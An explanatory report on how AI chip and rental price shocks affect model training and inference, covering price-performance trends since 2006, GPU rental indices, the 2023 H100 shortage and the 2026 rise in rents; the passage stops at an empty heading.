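# Compute Price Shocks and the Timing of AI: How Hardware Costs Affect Training and Inference

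## How the price of chips reaches AI progress

A compute price shock is a sudden change in what AI developers pay to buy or rent the specialized chips that train and run their models. Computing is the largest expense at the companies that build leading models, so a change in its price can alter how large a model they train, how many users they can serve and when they release their next model. Whether it has these effects, and how many months it shifts a release, depends on what else is changing. Chips improve every year, training methods also improve, and some developers' revenues have grown fast enough to cover much larger bills.

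### Chips, memory and compute

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplications and additions that many small circuits can do in parallel. The main examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor. A photograph of Nvidia's H100 in *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shows six stacks around the GPU. HBM holds the numbers that make up the model and sends them to the processor. When they arrive too slowly, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. HBM is also the most expensive part of the chip. The research group Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of component costs between early 2024 and late 2025.

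Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Analysts measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, or in chip-hours. The usual rental unit is the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU for one hour. A chip's price is a poor guide to the price of compute. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A chip's price-performance is its peak performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation.

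A cost change early in the supply chain usually shrinks in percentage terms before it reaches the developer. If memory makers raise HBM prices by 10 percent, a chip's component costs rise by about 6 percent. The chip's selling price also includes the designer's margin, so it rises by a smaller percentage if Nvidia only recovers the extra cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center, so the percentage increase shrinks again at that stage. Economists call the share of a cost change that reaches the next price in the chain its pass-through. Rents can also change when costs don't, because owners of scarce chips can charge as much as the highest bidder will pay.

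### What developers do with compute

Developers spend compute on experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments test ideas at various scales to find which ones work. A final training run produces the model that the company releases. Experiments and final training runs together make up research compute. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, which developers measure in tokens (pieces of words).

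Final training runs account for a small part of AI developers' R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates their share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their totals. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. These estimates are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and guess how busy the chips were. The percentages are also shares of spending rather than of operations performed. Chips are idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

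Research also cost more than inference at all four companies for which Epoch AI has published a breakdown, including Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
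| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports of internal documents, which were partly projections, and OpenAI's exclude the inference that Microsoft ran for its own products. All four predate the 2026 price rise.

Research and inference have also become harder to separate. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, is inference. Researchers also use finished models as coding assistants. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that such use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A price rise that makes tokens more expensive therefore makes research more expensive too.

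### Spending times price-performance

The compute that a developer obtains equals the money it spends divided by the price of a unit of compute. Stated as yearly growth:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

If a developer's spending grows by a factor of 2.7 in a year while price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49, its compute grows by a factor of about 4 (2.7 × 1.49). OpenAI's compute has grown at roughly that pace, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

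The figure of 1.49 comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch's analysts divided the combined peak performance of all chips sold by what buyers spent on them, then fitted a trend. The 90 percent interval runs from 1.36 to 1.66, which would put the developer in the example between 3.7 and 4.5 times. The figure describes purchase prices, and a company that rents chips can face a different trend for a year or two.

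Other growth rates fit the identity reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and their training compute by a factor of 5, close to the product 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2. For the industry as a whole, capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70 percent a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 gives 2.5, the same yearly growth factor that Epoch AI measures in the computing power of newly sold chips. The periods differ somewhat, and cloud companies build more than AI data centers, so the close match is partly luck.

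Growth in spending accounts for most of the growth in compute in these calculations. If price-performance stopped improving but the developer's spending still grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, its compute would double about every eight months instead of every six. This calculation is weak because it assumes that higher prices would not change spending growth. The identity holds whatever buyers do, so it cannot predict whether a developer facing higher prices will raise its budget, hold it or cut it.

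### From price to progress

The most direct effect is on the final training run. Denain and Wu convert the size of a run into dollars this way:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, takes about 11 million GPU-hours on H100-class chips at 25 percent utilization (the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves). At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $22 million. If the rent rises by 30 percent, the developer can pay $29 million, train with 23 percent less compute on the old budget, or wait until it has more money or better chips are available.

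However, a smaller final run is weak evidence that a developer is short of compute. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while its research compute bill was growing from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion a year. Most research spending goes to work other than final runs, so a developer that has to save money can protect the final run and cut experiments. Outsiders would notice little at first, but algorithmic progress would later slow, meaning the developer would take longer to find ways to reach the same capability with less compute.

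For inference, the developer can instead raise its prices, limit each customer's usage, or accept a thinner margin. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) described an industry that could not buy enough compute to meet demand, even with capital spending near $700 billion a year. Leaving customers unserved affects later models because customers' payments help fund the next round of chips.

Some developers keep buying compute when its price rises. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. In its prospectus, the company attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute on its multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of charges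 for a donation program. Part of that price gap may be the ordinary premium for renting at short notice, so the $5.0 billion doesn't measure the price rise. Anthropic went on buying despite the higher price, in a quarter when its revenue rose by 47 percent.

Expensive compute also gives engineers a reason to use it more efficiently. The possible savings are large. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for Meta's Llama 3 and got a better model. Showing that high prices cause such savings is harder, because developers gain from using less compute at any price.

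Finally, a price rise changes who can buy. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data center and part of another. MiniMax, which rents all its research compute, spent about 1 percent of that sum on it in a year. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A rise in rents doesn't change what Google pays for those chips, but it does raise the income Google gives up by not renting them out. The same shock can therefore stop one developer's project and barely affect another's, so its effect on the most advanced models depends on which developers it hits.

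### Level shocks and trend shocks

How much a price shock matters for AI progress depends on whether price-performance goes back to improving at its old rate. A level shock is a one-off rise or fall in price that leaves this rate unchanged afterward, while a trend shock is a lasting change in the rate itself.

Suppose prices jump by 30 percent, and compute per dollar then resumes growing by a factor of 1.49 a year. After this level shock, a dollar buys 77 percent of the compute it otherwise would have, both next year and three years from now. Now suppose instead that prices never jump, but the yearly growth factor drops to 1.2. Under this trend shock, a developer falls further behind the old path every year. After one year a dollar buys 81 percent of what it would have, a smaller loss than under the level shock, but after three years it buys only 52 percent.

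A temporary slowdown in chip price-performance is hard to tell from a lasting one while it is happening. According to Epoch AI's figures, price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over sales. An analyst in mid-2024 could easily have concluded that the period of rapid improvement was over.

### Three views of higher prices

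Some people expect higher prices to slow AI because past progress has closely followed compute. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers also say they depend on compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus, which says its ability to build and deploy models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". But companies have to list risks in a prospectus, and Anthropic's does not include an estimate of this one's size. Epoch AI expects growth in frontier compute to slow within a few years, but sees no reason for progress to stop when it does, because companies can keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

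Others hold that efficiency gains absorb the rise, but measured gains can overstate how much of it they offset. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Even a fivefold annual decline would cancel a 30 percent increase in about two months. But part of the measured decline comes from better hardware and economic forces, which a chip price shock disrupts, so a forecaster who sets the whole decline against the shock counts some of it twice. The decline also applies only to scores that some model has already reached, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

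On the third view, high prices are mostly a sign of how valuable AI has become. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of that year's tight supply and of a rise of about 30 percent in GPU-hour prices. If developers bid up rental prices because each dollar of compute earns them more than a dollar, then AI progress is raising prices, and forecasters would be wrong to assume that high prices slow progress. This argument applies best to the companies doing the bidding, because a university or a small developer pays the same higher prices without the new revenue.

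These views can all be partly right, because they concern different quantities. The first is about how much compute a budget buys, the second about how much compute a given capability needs, and the third about how large the budget is.

### The order of a forecast

A forecaster therefore starts by measuring the price, choosing between purchase and rental prices, and between spot prices for immediate use and contract prices for a fixed term. The forecaster then looks for the cause, because scarce supply and growing demand can produce the same price but have opposite implications for progress. The cause helps show how long the change will last, and so whether it is a level shock or a trend shock. From the size and duration of the change, the forecaster can estimate its effect on training runs and on the cost of serving models, then adjust for efficiency gains and for which developers lose access.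 It makes sense to convert the remaining loss of compute into months of delay only after these steps.

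## How to measure the price of AI compute, and what it has done since 2006

AI compute has no single market price. A developer can buy an Nvidia H100, rent one by the hour or reserve one for a year, and the prices of these options don't always move together. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the rent on a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38 percent. The firm's composite index, which combines many kinds of rental offer, doesn't show this rise. It went from $2.84 to $2.80 over the same months.

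### Which price to use

The purchase price is what a company pays to own the hardware, and sources differ on how much hardware they include. Epoch AI uses $26,000 for an H100 chip module alone in 2025, down from $30,000 in 2023. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives median asking prices for complete eight-GPU servers. These work out to $40,555 per GPU for new H100s, $30,750 for refurbished H100s and $68,035 for B300s, which are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The rest of the server accounts for part of the gap between $26,000 and $40,555, and sellers may also ask for more than buyers end up paying.

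Rents depend on how long the customer commits. Short-term rentals run for less than three months and include on-demand capacity, which a customer can start and stop at will for a posted hourly price. Mid-term contracts last from three months to about three years. AI labs dominate four- and five-year deals, reserving 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to SemiAnalysis, contracts account for most of the money in the rental market, but their prices are rarely public.

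Comparing chips of different generations also requires dividing price by performance. In one 2026 reading, SemiAnalysis' composite indexes put the rent of a B200, another Blackwell chip, at $3.68 an hour and that of an H100 at $2.82. The B200 costs 30 percent more per hour, but its peak speed is more than twice as high, so the same amount of peak computation costs at least a third less.

Purchase prices and long-term contract rents matter most for a forecast about the largest developers, because these companies get most of their compute that way. A lab that signed a five-year deal at a fixed rent in 2024 still pays that rent, whatever happens to the spot price. The price of one-year contracts is more useful as an early warning. Both ordinary customers and large buyers who need extra capacity sign these contracts, and SemiAnalysis considers their price the most sensitive sign of a tightening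 market. On-demand rents matter most for start-ups and university groups that rent a few GPUs at a time.

### From purchase price to hourly cost

To compare buying with renting, a forecaster has to convert the purchase price into a cost per hour. Suppose a company spends $50,000 per GPU all-in, meaning the chip and its share of the server, network and building, and borrows the whole sum. If it repays the loan in equal yearly amounts, each payment is:

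yearly payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

P is the sum borrowed, r the interest rate and n the number of years. At 10 percent over four years, the company pays $15,774 a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so if customers use the GPU 90 percent of the time, the company can charge for 7,884 hours. Dividing the payment by those hours gives $2.00 per GPU-hour, excluding power and staff. On these assumptions, every extra $1,000 on the purchase price adds four cents to the hourly cost.

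Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Assumption changed | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| None | $2.00 |
| Interest at 7 percent | $1.87 |
| Interest at 15 percent | $2.22 |
| Purchase price 30 percent higher | $2.60 |
| Repayment over six years | $1.46 |
| Resale for $10,000 after four years | $1.73 |
| Customers use the GPU 60 percent of the time | $3.00 |

The two interest rates in the example are close to those CoreWeave has faced. CoreWeave is one of the largest neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that 96 percent of its debt carried a rate of about 7 percent, because the customers behind those loans have top credit ratings, while buyers of its ordinary bonds had begun to demand 15 to 16 percent. In the example, going from 7 to 15 percent raises the hourly cost by 19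 percent without any change in the price of a chip, so nervous lenders can cause a compute price shock by themselves.

The lifetime of the chip matters more than the interest rate, and people disagree about how long that lifetime is. According to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts criticized cloud companies until late 2025 for spreading the cost of their GPUs over six years, because the analysts expected the chips to lose their value sooner. Hashrate Index lists refurbished H100s at an asking price of 76 percent of the new price, which suggests that a resale value of zero is too pessimistic, at least while chips are scarce.

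Idle time raises the cost most. An owner with idle GPUs has already spent the purchase price, so any rent above the cost of running them is better than none. Rents can therefore stay below the full hourly cost as long as owners have idle GPUs.

### How rental indices work

Several exchanges want to offer futures on GPU rents, which would let developers and chip owners fix a price in advance. These contracts need a reference price that both sides accept. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, asks whether compute is ready for futures trading. According to *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026), a summary by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, the regulator considers the market fragmented and notes that most prices are negotiated privately. Index publishers therefore have to gather prices themselves,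 and each does it differently.

Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index in May 2025, using 3.5 million prices from rental platforms. Providers bundle the same GPU with different amounts of memory, storage and networking, so the company first converts the offers to a common standard. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices. Both indices cover on-demand rents at neoclouds and leave out hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

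Ornn's index uses only completed rentals. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reports that Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn consider it the first index of this kind. Completed rentals are better evidence than advertised rates, because a provider may advertise a rate that nobody pays. But during a shortage the index misses unmet demand, because a customer who can't find a GPU completes no rental.

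SemiAnalysis publishes a contract index and a composite index. For the contract index, it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month, reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and checks the result against actual deals, some of which it arranges itself. The composite is an hourly weighted average. Under the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, each provider contributes at most one price an hour, and hyperscalers get more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. The H100 version also includes survey data on contracts, which the firm blends in gradually.

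This design helps explain why the composite barely moved in early 2026. Providers usually keep the on-demand price fixed and let the number of customers vary, so a posted price can stay flat for months and then jump, often after contract prices have moved. SemiAnalysis therefore recommends tracking what share of on-demand capacity is rented rather than the on-demand price. Its price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026, with no price.

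S&P Global's Platts, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, began publishing GPU compute prices in December 2026. Its 16 daily assessments cover on-demand and interruptible service for four Nvidia chips (the H100, H200, B200 and B300), priced in both dollars per GPU-hour and dollars per million output tokens (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). Interruptible capacity is normally cheaper because the provider can take it back at any time. Token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions in 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*), so the choice of unit can change the direction of the trend.

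The rules that keep bad data out of an index can also keep out real price changes. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft methodology the company has not yet approved, averages all on-demand quotes from a panel of neoclouds and marketplaces and limits each provider to a quarter of the weight. If a provider's average price changes by more than 33 percent between two hourly readings, the index drops that provider and readmits it only when its price is within 30 percent of the median of the others.

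Suppose a provider raises its price from $2.00 to $2.80 while the others still charge $2.00. The 40 percent rise exceeds the limit, so the index excludes the provider until the median of the others reaches about $2.15. The rule works well against typing errors, but in a sudden shortage the index would leave out the first providers to raise their prices sharply and understate the rise until others followed.

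### Why the indices disagree

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, 29 percent higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) warns against comparing the two directly because they use different data and cover different periods. The transaction figure was taken on one afternoon, while the advertised median covers most of a week and 36 listings from 34 providers.

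Weighting probably matters too. The transaction index gives more weight to higher-volume rentals, and large customers can usually negotiate a discount. Suppose one provider rents out 900 GPU-hours at $2.50, and nine small providers together rent out 100 at $3.60. The average price of an hour is then $2.61, close to what most of the compute costs, but a new customer comparing websites sees a median listing of $3.60.

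The 29 percent gap is about as large as the rise in GPU-hour prices that Epoch AI reported for 2026. Comparing a starting price from one index with a later price from another could therefore show a shock that never happened or hide a real one. Percentage changes within one index are safer to use than dollar levels. For example, the October transaction index rose 4.6 percent over 30 days, although it fell 1.8 percent in the final week.

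### Price-performance from 2006 to 2021

Rental indices are too new to show a long trend, so analysts rely on purchase prices for earlier years. In a 2022 study, Epoch AI combined two older datasets into a list of 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. The researchers left out earlier models, partly because those chips could not do general-purpose computing. They divided each model's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price and fitted an exponential trend.

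Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval, 2.24 to 2.72 years), or grew about 33 percent a year. For the 26 GPU models in the dataset that researchers had used for notable machine-learning systems, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the interval was wide (1.54 to 3.13 years) and the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI also noted that AI labs might have bought better GPUs over time, which would make the trend look steeper even if the hardware itself improved no faster. Epoch AI therefore treated about 2.5 years as the more reliable figure.

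The best GPU price-performance in each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. All these rates were much slower than "Huang's law", a claim by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which means doubling about every 1.1 years. His claim is about speed alone.

### Price-performance since 2023

The 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025 amounts to a doubling every 1.7 years, shorter than the two-year minimum its researchers considered plausible in 2022. But comparing the two figures can't establish that progress sped up, because the methods differ. The 2022 study counted every GPU model equally, regardless of sales, while the newer series covers 24 AI chips and weights each by how much buyers spent on it.

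The series measures a chip's performance as its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic gets the same score for both, so chip designers can't raise the score just by using fewer bits per number.

The spurts in this series also appear in yearly averages. The performance per dollar of chips bought rose 23 percent from 2023 to 2024 and 91 percent from 2024 to 2025. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, both Blackwell chips, went from none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024 to 79 percent by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's quarterly data. Over the same period, the H100's performance per dollar rose only about 11 percent, so buyers got more for their money mainly by switching to new chips.

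Export controls also contributed to the flat period. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US rules on exports to China, and it delivered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Leaving out the H20 would raise average performance per dollar for the second quarter of 2024 by about 8 percent.

The series has three limitations for anyone studying price shocks:

- It uses peak performance, and software, networking and memory determine how much of that peak a developer gets.
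- Apart from the H100 and H200, whose price falls a little each year, every chip keeps one price throughout. If sellers charged more for a GB300 during a shortage, the series would miss it.
- The data stop at the end of 2025, so they can't reveal the shock of 2026.

Google and Amazon did not sell their chips to outsiders in this period, so Epoch AI priced them at what each company paid its manufacturing partners. In late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought nearly six times the performance of a dollar spent on an H100. Part of this advantage comes from Google not paying Nvidia's profit margin, and a developer who rents TPUs from Google would not get the full advantage.

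*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) follows one product line over a longer period, using data on 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Launch prices rose by 14.8 percent a year, doubling about every five years, but speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 62.3 percent a year, so performance per dollar improved by 40.8 percent a year. The researchers did not adjust for inflation, and doing so would raise that figure by a few points.

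The main findings of the three studies are close to each other where they measure similar things:

| Chips | Period | What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPU models | 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 26 machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed | 40% | 2.1 years |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Peak speed, adjusted for bits | 49% | 1.7 years |
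| Nvidia data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Nvidia data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit speed | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | Memory bandwidth | 8% | 9.2 years |

A forecaster could reasonably use anything from 30 to 50 percent a year for arithmetic. Some of the past growth in 16-bit speed came from changes that Nvidia can't repeat. It added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic to its GPUs in 2016 and Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these two changes together raised 16-bit performance about tenfold.

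Memory has improved much more slowly. Per dollar, bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) grew by less than 8 percent a year, and capacity by 9 percent. When a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, as it often does during inference, the 49 percent figure greatly overstates the improvement.

### Cryptocurrency mining and the pandemic

None of these long series can show a temporary jump in street prices, because they give most chips a single price. The best-known jumps before the AI boom came from cryptocurrency mining. Ethereum's network paid people in its currency, ether, for calculations that gaming GPUs did well. Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to more than $1,300 a year later, and miners bought GPUs in bulk. In early 2018 many gaming cards sold for 50 to 100 percent above list price. The shock lasted about a year. Miners' demand collapsed when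 the price of ether did, and Nvidia ended 2018 with too many unsold cards.

The second mining boom began in late 2020 and lasted until mid-2022. In 2021, resellers often charged more than twice the $699 launch price for Nvidia's RTX 3080. This time mining was only one of several causes. People stuck at home were buying more electronics, and chip factories could not keep up. By early 2022 the average wait for a chip had roughly doubled, to about six months. Mining and the pandemic overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each raised prices. Ethereum ended mining on its network in September 2022, after card prices had come back down.

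Both booms mainly affected consumer cards. Students and small research groups who used gaming cards faced the higher prices, but developers trained the largest models on data-center GPUs such as Nvidia's V100 and A100. The pandemic shortage was worst for older, cheaper components, such as the chips that control power in cars and appliances.

Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a period that includes the whole second boom. The shortage did not stop that growth, but it could have slowed it a little. At that rate, a three-month delay would leave training compute about a third below trend. Leading models released in the same year can differ in compute by more than that, so such a delay would be hard to detect.

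### The H100 shortage of 2023

The first shock to specifically affect AI developers followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies rushed to buy H100s, and supply grew quickly but could not keep up. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on the H100 line rose sevenfold during 2023, from $1.8 billion to $13.4 billion (in 2025 dollars). The main bottleneck was advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the processor to its memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, said in September 2023 that it would need about a year and a half to catch up.

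The size of the shock is uncertain because SemiAnalysis' record of rental prices begins in the first half of 2023, when the shortage was already under way. One-year contracts already cost $2.70 to $3.40 per GPU-hour then, and the record has no earlier figure. SemiAnalysis recalls that server makers took advantage of the shortage to widen their margins greatly, and that server prices rose sharply. One-year rents began to fall clearly in early 2024, so the worst of the shortage lasted roughly a year.

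There is direct evidence that this shortage affected AI work, at least in serving users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the company was so short of GPUs that it would prefer people to use its products less. OpenAI could not get enough chips at the going rate, so a price index would have understated how serious the shortage was.

### The fall in H100 rents through 2025

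Rents then fell for almost two years. SemiAnalysis' price history gives these figures in dollars per H100-hour:

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
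| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |

The midpoint of the one-year range fell by 44 percent, from $3.05 to $1.70. The composite fell further, by 57 percent from its first reading. It had more room to fall because it gives extra weight to hyperscalers, whose posted prices in 2023 were far above those of the neoclouds.

Competition among owners caused much of the decline. Neoclouds had bought large numbers of GPUs and cared most about keeping them busy before Blackwell chips arrived, so they undercut each other. On the assumptions used earlier, loan payments on a new H100 server at Hashrate Index's asking price would come to $1.62 an hour, so a rent of $1.70 would leave eight cents for power, staff and the building. According to SemiAnalysis, rents stopped falling in late 2025 because growing use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and of inference in general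 kept H100s in demand. Most observers had expected rents to fall further as Blackwell spread.

Falling rents made training considerably cheaper. The run of 10^25 FLOP described earlier, which takes about 11 million GPU-hours, would have cost around $34 million at the one-year rent of early 2023 and $19 million at that of October 2025. This helped developers who rented on short contracts more than those who had bought their chips in 2023. Lower rents may also have encouraged the inference demand that later used up the spare capacity, although better models would have raised that demand anyway.

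One-year H100 rents nevertheless fell more slowly than new chips improved, declining by about 21 percent a year between early 2023 and October 2025. In Epoch AI's series, peak performance per dollar rises by 45 percent a year without adjusting for inflation, so the price of a given amount of peak performance falls by 31 percent a year. If H100 rents had fallen that fast, they would have been about $1.20 in October 2025 rather than $1.70. An old chip normally becomes cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, so a forecaster should compare rents with this expected decline as well as with last year's level. Compute can become more expensive than expected even while the rent on an H100 stays the same.

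## The price rise of 2026: scarce supply or growing demand

The 38 percent rise in one-year H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026 understates the shock, because rents had been falling by about 21 percent a year. If they had kept falling at that rate, a one-year contract would have cost about $1.54 per GPU-hour in March. It cost $2.35, or 53 percent more.

Most of the rise came early in 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that the rent passed $2.00 in late January, rose another 15 to 20 percent within about a month, and was heading for a similar increase in March. Many customers couldn't find GPUs at any price. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before late summer. Some renters renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, although chips that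 old would normally rent at a discount.

### Newer chips in the autumn

By the autumn, rents on newer chips were rising faster than the H100's had. Figures from Ornn's index of completed rentals, given in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), imply that the B200's rent rose 62 percent in under three months, from about $6.13 in late August to a peak of about $9.95 on November 8. Rents then fell back, but in early December B200 rents were still well above those of three months before on two separate indices, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026).

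| Chip and index | Earlier rent | Later rent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, SemiAnalysis one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| B200, Ornn | $6.38 (early September) | $8.92 (early December) | +40% |
| B200, SemiAnalysis | $5.52 (early September) | $6.62 (early December) | +20% |
| H200, Ornn | about $7.77 (November 11) | $6.53 (November 23) | −16% |
| B300, Ornn | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 (November 23) | −24% |

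The fall in prices was uneven across GPUs. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that prices rose for the B200, H100 and H200 in the last week of November but fell for the B300.

Owners were still earning far more than their costs. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that at December rents a cloud company earns back the price of a chip in about nine months. That agrees with the cost example in the previous section. A GPU that costs $50,000 all-in and is rented 90 percent of the time at $8.92 an hour brings in $50,000 in eight and a half months, before paying for power and staff.

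### The reports about SpaceX and Anthropic

In late November, news about SpaceX made investors ask whether the shortage was ending. SpaceX rents out a large number of GPUs in the data centers that Elon Musk's AI company xAI built. On November 24, SemiAnalysis told its clients that it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown", according to reporting by The Information that Parekh (2026) reproduces in *AI*. According to the note, SpaceX had cut its asking rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15.00–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, and Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s.

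The price cut brought small customers down to what large ones already paid. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GB200s and GB300s. That is roughly $11.50 per GPU-hour, which is within the new price range for small clusters. So small customers stopped paying extra for scarcity, but the cut doesn't show that large customers' rents fell. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk replied that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for tightly connected clusters, which suit large training runs. He also said that SpaceX's average rent was rising. SpaceX has an obvious interest in saying so, but its average could rise despite the price cut.

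It is too early to say that Anthropic "gave back" the H200s, because SpaceX资讯 describes the decision as final but IT之家 reports only that Anthropic might not renew. SpaceX was offering the cluster to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23 percent below the market rent at the time, so it apparently expected both a vacancy and lower rents. The two companies also disagree about how long their wider deal will last. Anthropic executives told analysts that it would not run past the middle of 2027, but Musk says Anthropic told him it would very likely continue and wanted much more capacity. The difference matters a great deal because Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity is available. The H200 decision alone is weak evidence of falling demand, since a developer that drops older chips while newer ones arrive can still be increasing its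 total compute.

### Telling supply from demand

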